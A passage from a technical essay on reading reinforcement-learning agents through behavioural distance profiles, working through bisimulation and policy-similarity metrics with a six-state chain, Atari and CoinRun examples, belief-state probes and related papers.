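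If all rewards are 0 or 1, the on-policy distance in a deterministic game has a simple form. Write M for the discounted sum of the rewards that arrive at the same step from both states. Then

d(s, t) = V(s) + V(t) − 2M.

A reward that arrives at the same step from both states counts in both values but adds nothing to the distance, so it has to be subtracted twice from the sum of the values. In the chain, x0 and x3 have values of 1.40 and 0.81, and the reward ahead of x3 arrives at the same step as one ahead of x0. The distance is 1.40 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.59, as in the table.

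If an agent playing Space Invaders destroys an alien about every 15 steps, or once a second, each state has a value of around 6 or 7. Few rewards coincide by chance, so a typical state in the middle of the game is about 12 away from the opening. One second before a hit, its reward has a weight of 0.86 in the distance. The weight rises to 1 at the hit, and the reward then drops out of the sum. The exact distance should therefore rise slowly before each hit and then fall suddenly by about 1.

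Castro's peaks come at roughly the right moments, but the distance jumps when the alien dies instead of climbing slowly and then dropping. This may be because ψ cannot predict distant rewards precisely. If the exact timing of those rewards cannot be determined from the two representations, the squared loss pushes the output towards an average over the possibilities. Distant rewards then contribute a fairly constant amount, and only a hit that is about to happen stands out. Whether the distance jumps or climbs slowly, it should peak just before the score goes up. Past rewards do not affect the distance, so a rise that starts after the alien has died cannot come from the reward for that alien.

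Values would also be low at the start of a game if it restarts in exactly the same state and the agent plays the same way, because all the rewards then match and the distance is zero. A new level is only similar to the opening, and a delay of a single step can make the exact distance large. Low values at a new level are therefore more likely if ψ averages over the exact timing than if it reproduces the true metric.

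In Pong, rewards come only from points, so the formula predicts the peaks seen when the agent scores. It also predicts peaks of similar height when the opponent scores, because rewards of −1 and 1 are equally far from 0. Castro mentions no such peaks, though a strong agent concedes few points.

This explanation fits the plateaus in Asterix less well. Until a reward arrives, each reward ahead of the agent gains about 1% in weight per step, so the distance may look flat over a short stretch unless rewards start or stop lining up with those ahead of the reference state. But rewards can still arrive while the player stands still, since objects can move into the player. The agent's representation may also change very little while the player stays in one place, which would make any distance computed from it nearly flat.

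Castro found the frames before death furthest from the opening state, which is puzzling because reward timing would usually put them closer than average. When the agent is about to lose its last life, it has no more rewards to come, so V(t) and M are both zero and the distance is the value of the opening state. In the example above, that is 6 or 7, about half the distance of an ordinary moment in the middle of the game. If the agent has lives left, it still loses some time in which it could have scored, which also tends to reduce the distance.

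There are several possible explanations. Aliens may be low on the screen when they are most dangerous, so shots reach them sooner and the agent scores quickly just before it dies. The network may also be inaccurate for states that are rare in the buffer. The published target has no separate term for the end of a game, and Castro does not say how he handled the last transition, which could affect the estimates for the states before it. More interestingly, the agent's representation may set dangerous states apart, and this separation may carry over into the output of ψ even though it does not reflect the rewards.

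The evidence for this reading is also weak. Castro shows the four furthest frames from a single run and gives no count to support "typically". Successive frames are so similar that all four could come from the seconds before one death.

### How much can the plots support?

The way Castro used the plots limits what anyone else can infer from them. He took the peaks at recognisable events as a sign that ψ had learned a sensible metric. Someone who wants to know what the agent distinguishes has to argue in the other direction, from a metric already known to be accurate to the importance of the events. The same peaks cannot support both conclusions, and the grid world provides the only independent test of the method. Castro himself describes ψ as approximating the metric between two states "independent of their representation", which makes it an estimate of a property of the game under the agent's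 policy. (Whether the agent or the metric network makes the distinctions is a separate problem, taken up later.)

An independent test was possible in Atari too. When the game and the policy are deterministic, the reward-timing formula gives the distance between the opening and any later state from the rewards in a single recorded run. The run only has to continue for a few hundred steps after the later state or until the game ends. Castro reports no such test, so the size of the error in the Atari distances is unknown.

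He also gives no statistics on the events, such as how many alien deaths coincided with a peak or how many peaks occurred when nothing notable happened. These figures matter because matches are easy to find when events are frequent. If an alien dies every 15 steps and a viewer accepts any peak within three steps of a death, then 7 of every 15 steps count as a match, and nearly half of all peaks would match even if they came at random.

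The way Castro chose his training settings may also have affected the peaks at meaningful events. He tried seven learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment), six batch sizes, seven intervals for replacing the older copy, and networks with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 128 units. These allow 3,528 combinations, and he ran each one he tried three times. He kept the one with "the best overall performance across all games", except that he gave Pong a learning rate about 13 times higher than the other two games. He does not say how he measured performance. If he used the training loss, the peaks are a finding, but if he preferred settings whose plots made sense to him, they are partly a result of that selection.

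The output of ψ may also fail to behave like a distance because, as Castro points out, it need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. Training pushes it towards symmetry, because each batch contains every pair in both orders with the same difference in reward. A researcher can check the symmetry by swapping the two inputs and plotting the profile again. Training does not enforce the triangle inequality, so two states with low values in a profile are not guaranteed to be close to each other.

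The paper also omits the scale of the rewards used to train ψ, which is needed to compare the heights of peaks. If ψ learned from the actual changes in score, an alien worth many points would produce a larger peak than one worth few, even though agents trained on rewards of +1 and −1 cannot learn that difference. If ψ also learned from rewards of +1 and −1, all aliens would count equally.

The method does not directly apply to games with randomness. The target uses one observed next state for each transition, which is enough only if no other next state was possible. Castro suggests building a model of the environment from the replay buffer and using it to estimate the Wasserstein distance, but leaves this to future work.

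### Comparing all pairs of states

A later study avoids several of these problems by using a much smaller environment. In *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021) trained DQN agents on a 3 × 3 grid and compared raw latent distances with an exact bisimulation metric for every pair of states. A distance profile uses only the reference state's row in such a table of pairwise distances. The comparison needed no metric network, so the latent distances came directly from the agent.

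In this environment, the agent can move forward or rotate, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Each state also includes an irrelevant feature with five possible values, chosen at random. Every combination of position and orientation therefore has five bisimilar versions, and an ideal representation would be the same for all five.

Albers and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sets of distances, which is 1 if they match perfectly apart from scale. In the agent they followed most closely, states with an immediate reward were the first to form a separate group. After the agent replaced its older copy of the network for the first time, states two steps from a reward split off into another group. The correlation with the bisimulation metric rose during this early phase but never reached 1.

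It then fell again around the 200th episode, as the distances came to reflect differences in the optimal action values instead. By the time the agent had settled on the best policy, their correlation with those differences was close to 1. The bisimulation metric in this study compares all actions, including ones a good agent would avoid, so a trained agent doesn't need to match it exactly. But the result shows that raw latent distances can follow action values more closely than they follow a behavioural distance. A profile drawn from a Rainbow agent's raw latent distances might therefore look quite different from the one Castro obtained with ψ, even with the same game and reference state.

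## How much depends on the choice of reference state?

Each point on a distance profile measures how far the current state is from the reference state. A peak can therefore depend as much on the reference as on the event on the screen, and the same moment can be a peak with one reference and a dip with another.

### The chain from other references

In the six-state chain, the agent moves from x0 to x5 and then to an end state. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving x2 and another for leaving x5. The table shows the exact distances from four reference states, with γ = 0.9 as before.

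| Current state | From x0 | From x2 | From x3 | From the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0 | 3.13 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| x1 | 2.96 | 3.29 | 2.37 | 1.56 |
| x2 | 3.13 | 0 | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| x3 | 0.59 | 2.54 | 0 | 0.81 |
| x4 | 2.30 | 2.63 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| x5 | 2.40 | 0.73 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| End | 1.40 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0 |

The distance from x0 or from the end state peaks at x2 and x5, just before each reward. But when x2 is the reference, x5 is the closest other state, because a reward is about to arrive in both. The choice of reference state therefore determines whether x5 looks unlike the reference or like its best match.

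Moving the reference by a single step can also change the curve. The distance to x4 is 2.30 from x0 but 0.66 from x1, because the next reward is one step away from both x1 and x4. Castro used the first frame of the game as the reference, and an exact profile from the second frame might look quite different.

The columns for x0 and x3, however, are almost the same curve. In every row but the first, the distance from x3 is 0.59 smaller than the distance from x0, and 0.59 is also the distance between x0 and x3. By the triangle inequality, profiles from two references cannot differ at any step by more than the distance between the references. A second reference close to the first therefore adds little information.

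### A reference with no rewards ahead

The distance from the end state to any other state equals that state's value, so the profile is a plot of the values. This follows from the formula in the previous section, d(s, t) = V(s) + V(t) − 2M, where M is the discounted sum of the rewards that arrive at the same step from both states. If the reference s has no rewards ahead, V(s) and M are both zero, and the distance is V(t).

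The same thing happens in a random environment, because there is only one way to match the two futures when one of the states only leads back to itself. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and then leads with equal probability back to itself or to the second, which never gives a reward. The first state's value and its distance from the second are both about 1.8.

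This holds only if rewards are never negative. Otherwise the distance adds up the sizes of the rewards and ignores their signs. In Pong, a point the agent is about to lose would raise the distance from a rewardless state but lower the value.

For any other reference, V(s) only shifts the curve up or down. The curve's shape comes from the value of the current state and the overlap M, and of these two, only M depends on the reference.

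Low distances from a reference state just before failure don't reliably mark danger. An agent about to lose its last life has no rewards ahead, so the profile is again a value plot. It is low wherever few rewards are coming, including stretches in which nothing threatens the agent. If the agent has lives left, the distance also depends on how the rewards in its next life line up with those ahead of the current state. Raw latent distance is better suited to detecting danger because the timing of rewards is not built into it.

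### What one reference leaves open

In the chain, x4 and x5 are at distances 2.30 and 2.40 from x0, so that stretch of the profile looks like a plateau. But x4 and x5 are 1.90 apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances from x0 only restrict the distance between them to the range from 2.40 − 2.30 = 0.10 to 2.40 + 2.30 = 4.70.

The lower bound makes jumps more informative than plateaus. If an exact profile rises by 2 between two moments, the states at those moments are at least 2 apart, whichever reference state is used.

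Other references can narrow the range. State x1 is 0.66 from x4 and 2.56 from x5, so x4 and x5 are at least 1.90 apart. The end state is 0.90 from x4 and 1.00 from x5, so x4 and x5 are also at most 1.90 apart, which makes the distance exactly 1.90. Using x3 along with x0 would have helped much less, lowering the upper bound from 4.70 to 3.52 and leaving the lower bound at 0.10.

Some search programs use the same bounds to avoid calculating distances. They store the distance from every item to a few fixed reference points, called pivots, and skip any item whose lower bound puts it too far from the query. *Ptolemaic Indexing* (2009) explains that several pivots normally strengthen the bound, because the program can use the highest of their lower bounds. A pivot is most useful when it is much closer to one of the two items than to the other, as x1 is to x4. *On Projections to Linear Subspaces*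 (2022) explains that each reference confines an item to a shell around that reference, so an item measured from several references must lie where their shells intersect.

These bounds can fail if the estimated distances violate the triangle inequality, as those from Castro's network ψ may. Suppose ψ estimates the distance between x1 and x5 as 3.20 instead of 2.56 and gets every other distance right. The lower bound for x4 and x5 becomes 3.20 − 0.66 = 2.54, which is more than the true distance. The upper bound from the end state is 1.90, so a researcher who also used that reference could see the contradiction, but one who used only x1 would not. Adding references can even make the lower bound worse, because the highest of several lower bounds is the one most likely to be inflated by an overestimated distance.

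A researcher who has the network can avoid the bounds by giving it x4 and x5 directly. Checking many sets of three states would also show how often the inequality fails. Another option is to use a network that cannot violate the inequality. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) introduces several such designs, including some for distances that depend on direction.

Another problem is that squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. The MICo distance obeys it, but has to be corrected for the non-zero distance of a state from itself. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the corrected version is a squared distance. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the ends, which is more than the sum of the two steps. Taking the square root restores the triangle inequality.

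### Averaging over many references

Averaging the distances from many references may seem safer. For the chain, averaging over all seven states gives 1.83, 1.91, 2.01, 1.40, 1.44, 1.49 and 1.06, in order from x0 to the end. These averages rise and fall in the same places as value.

The resemblance follows from the averaging. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, and a fraction p of the references have a reward at any given step ahead. The average overlap is then p times V(t), and the average distance is (1 − 2p)V(t) plus a constant. If an alien dies every 15 steps in Space Invaders, p is 1/15 and the average profile is a value plot shrunk by 13% and moved upwards. Averaging therefore removes most of the information that a reward-based distance profile adds to value, though an average of raw latent distances can still show how unusual a state is.

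Keeping the distances separate preserves much more. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) keep all of them, describing a goal by the list of its distances from every other state. Their distance is based on the time needed to reach the goal, and in a deterministic environment it is the length of the shortest path. They prove that the list contains enough information to act optimally towards the goal, and that under certain assumptions it leaves out irrelevant noise.

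### Goal images in robot learning

Robotics researchers also plot distances from a fixed reference, usually a picture of the finished task. A network turns this goal image and the current camera image into vectors, and the distance between the vectors should fall as the robot makes progress. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots several such measures for a simulated point moving towards a goal. The pixel distance stays at the same noisy level until the point is near the goal, while the learned measure tracks the number of steps left.

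Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network on videos of people doing a wide range of tasks. They used each decrease in the network's distance to the goal image as a reward for a robot. They also plotted this distance over videos of people and robots, and found that it fell more smoothly than with other networks, whose curves had more bumps (steps at which the distance rises). A robot that tries to reduce the distance can get stuck in front of a bump, so bumps are a defect here, whereas the peaks in Castro's plots are the finding.

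Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) trains the distance to reflect the discounted number of steps to the goal, without using rewards from the task. In the chain, x3, x4 and x5 are 3, 2 and 1 steps from the end state, so a time-to-goal curve falls steadily. The reward-based distances of these states from the end state are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, so a reward-based curve rises as the agent approaches and drops to zero only when it arrives. A reward-based profile is therefore a poor measure of progress when its reference state is the goal.

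Time to goal also depends on direction. The agent can go from x0 to x3 in three steps but can never go back. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, point out that Euclidean distance cannot express this because it is the same in both directions. They train a directed cost instead. On recordings of the simulated task Push-T, this cost had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between two states, compared with 0.65 for raw latent distance.

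Raw latent distance can also stop distinguishing nearer states from farther ones when both are far from the reference. In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) studied a network trained to predict its own next representation, using recorded runs from two simulated navigation tasks. They compared pairs of states about 100 steps from the same goal, one five steps closer than the other. The raw distance ranked 53% of pairs correctly on one task and 50% on the other, which is close to guessing.

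Yu and Ye trace this to an identity. The average squared distance between an earlier state and a later goal is a term that depends on how widely each varies, minus twice their covariance, which measures how closely they vary together. The covariance changes less and less as the gap in time grows, so the distance levels off. A small metric network trained on the same representations raised the two figures to 68% and 62%, so the representations still contained information about the order of the states that the raw distance did not reflect. A plateau far from the reference may have the same cause, and measuring from a reference closer in time can show whether the representation is still changing.

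Other recent work changes where the reference comes from. VIP's network learned from videos of people, so its curves reflect that training more than any robot's policy. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) is closer to reading an agent, because it reuses the image encoder of the robot's own policy and constructs a separate reference for each task. *RynnValue* (2026) needs no goal image. The user describes the goal in words, and the model estimates the time left.

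### Which profiles to report

The first frame is a reasonable default reference state for an Atari game because every episode has one, choosing it takes no judgement, and it suits questions about restarts and new levels. But researchers should publish profiles from several reference states and choose those states before looking at the curves, because with enough candidates they can easily find one that makes the event they want to highlight stand out.

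The reference states should be far apart. To show which peaks value alone would produce, the researcher should either include a reference state with no rewards ahead or plot value alongside the profiles.

Another useful reference is a state just before an earlier instance of the event in question. If two alien deaths count as alike under the distance, the second should appear as a dip, as x5 does from x2. In Space Invaders, if distances are typically around 12, the dip in an exact profile would be only about 2 deep and last a single step, because the other rewards ahead would rarely coincide. A metric network that blurs the timing might not show it.

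The researcher can then report how many reference states show each peak. In the chain, the peak at x5 appears from five of the seven states, all except x2 and x5 itself. A peak that appears from most reference states may still come entirely from the timing of rewards, as this one does.

A researcher with a trained metric network can also plot the distances between all pairs of states as an image, with one profile in each row. For a 500-step recording, this means computing 250,000 distances, about as many as ψ processed in 15 training steps.

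## Do the distances show what the agent distinguishes or what the game rewards?

The six-state chain has essentially no agent, yet its distance profile still has two peaks. A trained Atari agent has a representation, but Castro trained the metric network ψ on the game's rewards after the agent had finished learning. A peak in the output of ψ shows that ψ could predict a difference in future rewards from the representation, but not whether the agent uses the same information to choose its actions.

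Castro meant the estimates of ψ to be independent of the representation, unlike those of DeepMDP, a training method that measures the distance between two states by the distance between their vectors. If ψ approximated the bisimulation metric perfectly, two agents with the same policy would produce the same distance profile, even if their representations had little in common. As ψ becomes more accurate, its output therefore depends less on the agent's representation.

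### Information present and information used

A good defence of the method is that ψ's only inputs are the two representations, φ(s) and φ(t). If the agent's network produced the same 512 numbers for a state just before an alien dies and for a state with no hit coming, ψ would have to put both at the same distance from the reference. An accurate peak at the hit therefore shows that the representation contains information that separates the two states. The network could have discarded this information between the screen and φ, so the peak is some evidence about the agent.

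The agent may not use everything its representation contains. Suppose one of the 512 numbers gave the time until the next reward, but the final layer gave that number a weight of zero for every action. A metric network could still use it to produce an excellent profile. Erasing the number would ruin the profile without changing any action value.

Training makes such an extreme case unlikely, because the agent must anticipate rewards to estimate values. However, information can change the estimated values without changing the choice of action. In Space Invaders, a shot takes time to reach its target. Once it is on course to hit an alien, the reward will arrive almost regardless of what the agent does next, so all six action values rise by about the same amount and the preferred action stays the same. The profile peaks when the shot hits, some time after the agent decided to fire it.

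A flexible enough network can also recover information from an agent that has learned nothing. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied agents with a recurrent layer, which carries a memory of past events from one step to the next. They trained a separate network to predict the ideal summary of the evidence seen so far from this layer's activity. The error was low even before the agents were trained. They suggest that a random recurrent layer may give every history its own pattern of activity, which a powerful network can translate into almost anything that depends on the history. The convolutional layers of an untrained Atari agent may similarly preserve much of the screen, so a trained agent's profile is stronger evidence of what the agent has learned if an untrained agent gives a worse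 result.

### A peak at the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents had learned to run right, which had always earned the reward in training.

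We can work out what such an agent's distance profile would look like on one of its training levels, though this is not a reported result. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the level, and the reference is the first state, 200 steps before the reward. The exact distance from the reference to a state k steps before the reward is then 0.99²⁰⁰ + 0.99ᵏ. This is 0.27 after the first step, 0.50 halfway through the level and 1.13 just before the coin.

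On these levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand wall collect the same reward at the same time, so their exact profiles are identical. A metric network could even produce this curve from a representation that contains no information about the coin, because closeness to the wall predicts the reward equally well. The curve therefore doesn't establish that the coin matters to the agent, although it appears to. Moving the coin would help to show whether the agent is heading for the coin or the wall.

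The agent may distinguish between states even when the profile is flat. Two routes around an obstacle are at distance zero from each other if they bring the same rewards at the same times, even though the agent has to tell them apart to follow either one.

The states in the grid world of Albers and colleagues include an irrelevant feature. A behavioural distance ignores this feature completely, but an agent with a hidden layer of 10 units did not. At the end of training, the correlation between its latent distances and the bisimulation metric was only 0.11. The correlation was 0.98 for an agent of the same size with an extra training objective that pushed the two sets of distances together, and this agent's representation depended much less on the irrelevant feature. A profile built from rewards would not have shown this difference between the two agents.

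### Measuring the vectors directly

Raw latent distance compares the agent's own vectors without using the metric network, so it can reveal distinctions unrelated to reward, such as the irrelevant feature in the grid world. But the size of a difference between two vectors may have little to do with how much that difference matters to the agent.

One reason is scale. Suppose a representation has two features, with the reference state at (0, 0), state s at (3, 1) and state t at (1, 2). The Euclidean distances from the reference are 3.2 for s and 2.2 for t. If we multiply the second feature by 10 in every state and divide its weights in the final layer by 10, every action value stays the same, so the agent plays exactly as before. But s is now at (3, 10) and t at (1, 20), with distances of 10.4 and 20.0, so t is now farther from the reference than s.

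The same adjustment is possible for any hidden unit in common networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. It involves multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Two agents can therefore make identical decisions and have different raw profiles. Angular distance stays the same when all the features grow by the same factor, but rescaling a single feature changes it.

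Albers and colleagues' input encodings show how large the effect can be. In one encoding, the irrelevant feature takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and in another, 0 to 4. The second set of values is the first multiplied by 4, so both encodings contain the same information. Yet distances among the encoded states correlate with the bisimulation metric at 0.251 in the first encoding and 0.015 in the second.

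Unused dimensions also distort the distances. Of the six directions in latent space that can affect the action values in Space Invaders, at most five affect a DQN agent's choice of action, since adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which is highest. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two representations is the squared difference along the directions that affect the choice plus the squared difference along all the others. If these differences are 1 and 10, the distance is 10.05. Doubling the first difference raises the distance to only 10.20, a 1.5% increase that would be hard to see in a plot.

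Comparing action values solves both problems, because rescaling a feature does not change them and the unused directions do not affect them. But this comparison misses anything the agent represents that does not affect its output, which may be what the researcher wanted to find.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Distances in an early layer reflect the screen image more directly, while distances in the penultimate layer, which is one step from the action values, may largely follow those values. Neither layer is the agent's true representation, and distances that plateau in one layer may still peak in another.

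### Agents with a known ideal

In small environments, researchers can calculate an ideal representation and compare an agent's vectors with it. Albers and colleagues take the ideal to be a representation whose Euclidean distances are proportional to the bisimulation metric, and they call it the *coarsest Markov state representation*. *Learning What to Attend to* (Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek, 2020), a summary of the same project, explains that this is the smallest representation from which an agent can still predict the next reward and state. None of the project's agents learned it exactly.

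With one of the encodings, among networks large enough to learn the best policy, those with bigger hidden layers ended training slightly closer to the ideal (the correlation with layer size was 0.27) and slightly further from a representation organised by action values (−0.20). Both correlations are weak, but Albers and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A small hidden layer has to arrange the states by action value for the output layer to compute the values correctly, while a bigger one can also represent other distinctions. The raw profiles of two agents with the same policy may therefore differ simply because one network is larger.

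Albers and colleagues also tested whether these other distinctions were useful. They changed how actions moved the agent around the grid, then trained a new output layer while keeping the hidden layer fixed. For two of the three encodings, networks with larger hidden layers tended to estimate the new action values more accurately. Part of this advantage comes from the greater flexibility of larger networks, but the rest suggests that the hidden layer contained information about the environment that the original task had not required.

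Kuo and colleagues compared agents with a different ideal. In their tasks, the agent has to infer part of the situation from experience because it is hidden. In one task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, each with two settings. The first machine pays out with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on its setting, and the second with probability 0.4 or 0.6. At each step, each machine has a one in ten chance of switching settings, and the agent never sees which setting a machine is in. The agent only needs to remember how likely each machine is to be in a given setting. These two probabilities are the *belief state*, the ideal summary of everything the agent has experienced.

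The study compared a standard agent, trained only on reward, with an agent whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds into a bottleneck layer of eight units in this task. Both agents came close to the best possible score.

For each layer, Kuo and colleagues trained one network to calculate the belief state from the agent's vector and another to calculate the agent's vector from the belief state. If the first network succeeds, the agent's vector contains the information in the belief state. If the second also succeeds, the vector contains little else. The table gives the mean squared errors for the slot-machine task.

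| Agent and layer | Error from agent to belief state | Error from belief state to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, recurrent | 0.0004 | 0.105 |
| Standard, bottleneck | 0.0034 | 0.035 |
| Predictive, recurrent | 0.0005 | 0.049 |
| Predictive, bottleneck | 0.0093 | 0.015 |

Judged by the first column alone, the standard agent's recurrent layer would seem to be the best match for the ideal. The second column shows that the layer also contains a great deal that the belief state does not. Castro's ψ works in the direction of the first column, since it tries to recover one particular quantity from the representation. Even a perfect result would leave open how much else the representation distinguishes. (Errors in the second column also depend on the size of a layer's activations, so comparisons between layers are rough.)

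Another part of the test comes closer to measuring what the agent uses. Kuo and colleagues reconstructed vectors from the belief state, fed them to the rest of the agent's network and measured the change in the agent's return. For the standard agent, the return changed by 0.010 with the recurrent layer and 0.012 with the bottleneck, although the reconstruction error was three times as large for the recurrent layer. Most of the additional detail in that layer apparently made little difference to how well the agent played.

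In a harder task, one of ten machines, the target, pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh machine, the oracle, pays less than the target, but its payout identifies the target. For example, a payout of 0.3 means that the third machine is the target. The standard agent learned to try the oracle first, but did not consistently use this information to choose the target.

The belief state was nevertheless easy to recover from the agent's recurrent layer, with an error of 0.005. The error was 0.065 in the bottleneck, which lies between the recurrent layer and the choice of action. Both errors varied a lot between training runs. The test games came from an ideal player, whose choices also reveal the right machine, and the recurrent layer received those choices as input. Still, a researcher who looked only at the recurrent layer would think the agent was better informed than its play suggests.

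### Looking for meaningful clusters

Nobody can calculate an ideal representation for most video games, so researchers often look for groups of similar vectors and check whether the states in each group have something in common. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out a weakness of doing this with Atari games. Their scenery is fixed, so states with similar meanings also tend to have similar pixels. The researchers used four games, including CoinRun, that generate a new layout for each level.

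Earlier studies used t-SNE, a method designed to arrange high-dimensional vectors on a flat map while keeping neighbours together. Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun and found that the map changed drastically when they removed half of the states or reran t-SNE with a different random seed. Closeness on such a map is therefore poor evidence that an agent treats two states alike. Distances between the original vectors do not have this problem.

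Their alternative is a small network that learns a fixed two-dimensional map and divides it into clusters while the agent learns to play. Fifteen people watched clips from three games, grouped by cluster, and rated from 1 to 5 three statements about how interpretable the groups were. Seven of the nine average ratings were above 4. In the game Ninja, Zhang and colleagues could describe the clusters in ordinary language as skills a person might pick out while learning to play.

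Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents form meaningful groups of states on their own, but their design makes this hard to establish. The clustering network trains together with the agent, and the agent's policy receives the cluster label as an input. They explain that this joint training makes the clusters denser in the agent's latent space. On the t-SNE map of CoinRun, an ordinary agent's states showed no clear clusters. The groups that people found easy to interpret may therefore result partly from the clustering method.

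### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Another response is to keep the recursion but change what it compares. The *policy similarity metric*, which Agarwal, Machado and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the difference between rewards with a difference between the agent's actions. In a deterministic game with a deterministic policy, we can count a difference of 1 whenever two actions are not the same. The distance is then

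d(s, t) = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …,

where cₖ is 1 if the agent's actions k steps after s and k steps after t differ, and 0 if they are the same.

In the six-state chain, the agent has no choices, so all these distances are zero and both peaks disappear. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right along a flat stretch takes the same action at every step, so approaching the coin need not produce a peak. Approaching an obstacle that the agent has to jump over would produce one.

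Unlike a difference in reward, the difference in action measured by the first term, c₀, must come from information that the agent uses, because the agent's final layer computes the current action from φ. The later terms also depend on how the game responds, so when γ is close to 1, the distance again describes both the agent and its environment.

The metric cannot identify the CoinRun agent's goal on the training levels. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the wall may take the same actions on all of these levels. If they do, every distance based on their behaviour will be the same, whether it compares rewards or actions. Their representations, or their behaviour on other levels, might still differ.

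An action-based distance also misses whatever the agent anticipates but cannot influence. If a laser bolt is about to hit the cannon and no move can save it, the agent's value estimate may fall sharply while its next action stays the same. The distance also counts differences that don't matter, such as moving left in one state and right in another when nothing is nearby. It is as sensitive to timing as the reward-based version. If an agent alternates between left and right, its actions from two successive states differ at every step, so with γ = 0.99 the states are 100 apart, the largest distance possible.

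In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) describe a further problem that arises when the environment or the policy is random. In practice, researchers estimate the policy similarity metric by drawing a next state independently for each of the two states being compared. If a state leads with equal probability to one of two very different states, and we compare it with itself, the two draws will disagree half the time. The estimate will then average half the distance between the possible next states, when it should be zero. This error could produce a peak in a distance profile at a moment when the future is merely unpredictable.

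*Entangled bisimulation* uses the same random numbers to generate actions and next states for both of the states being compared. When a state is compared with itself, both copies therefore take the same action and move to the same next state, so the distance is zero. The method is practical when a model generates actions and next states from random numbers that the researcher can reuse. A recording of a game does not allow this.

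Bertran and colleagues designed their method to help agents ignore visual distractions, but it is also useful for thinking about distance profiles. It works with any measure of difference between two state-action pairs that behaves like a distance, so the measure need not be based on rewards. They also note that in an earlier method based on reward differences, doubling every reward doubles the average distance between states. A distance based on actions changes only if the policy does. Researchers still have to choose which differences the profile will show.

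### From game moves to conversations

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the action-based recursion to language-model agents that talk to a user and operate software tools over many turns. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is a reply or a tool call. Such agents often have no reward at each turn, so another language model, GPT-4.1, compares their actions. It assigns a difference of 0 if two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. In a check, it rated 97.6% of 1,602 pairs of identical tool calls as equivalent. It rated 93.9% of 343 pairs as contradictory when the calls gave the same tool different instructions.

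Abichandani and colleagues measure each state's distance from itself rather than from a chosen reference state. They start two independent runs from the same conversation and add up their disagreements. Bertran and colleagues treat a positive self-distance as an error, but Abichandani and colleagues use it to measure how inconsistent the agent is. With γ = 0.8, the sum mostly covers the next five turns. If the sum is 0.1, two independently chosen next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time.

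The comparison goes turn by turn, so it has the same problem with timing. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first, the distance includes two contradictions even though both customers end up with the same bookings.

To estimate the distance without repeated runs, Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network on vectors that a separate text encoder produces from the conversation. The network does not use the agent's activations. A high estimate means that the agent's behaviour is likely to diverge after such a conversation, but it does not show how the agent represents the conversation. The method is therefore even further removed from the agent's representation than Castro's ψ, which takes φ as its input.

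They then trained agents to reduce the estimate and measured the actual disagreement between eight runs of each task. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the disagreement fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a set of general tasks, but hardly changed on a set of airline customer-service tasks (0.873 before and 0.875 after). On one of the airline tasks, the variation between runs fell, but so did average progress, from 0.375 to 0.125. A distance that leaves out rewards cannot be used to tell an agent that reliably succeeds from one that reliably fails.

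## Does training an agent on behavioural distances make its representation easier to read?

Raw latent distances have no fixed meaning, and the behavioural distances that a metric network estimates may have little to do with how the agent arranges its own vectors. Some researchers therefore add a term to the agent's training loss that penalises any mismatch between the distance from φ(s) to φ(t) and a behavioural distance between s and t. If the mismatch disappeared, the distance between two vectors would equal the behavioural distance between their states.

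Training with the extra term produces a different agent, so its profiles cannot show what an ordinary DQN or Rainbow agent distinguishes. Its distances also have the intended meaning only if training made them match the definition, which is hard to check when the environment is too large to calculate the exact distances.

### Building the distance into the vectors

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) for agents that steer simulated robots and cars from camera images. DBC compares pairs of transitions from the replay buffer. For transitions that start in s and t, training pushes the distance between φ(s) and φ(t) towards

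|r(s) − r(t)| + γ W₂(P̂(s), P̂(t)).

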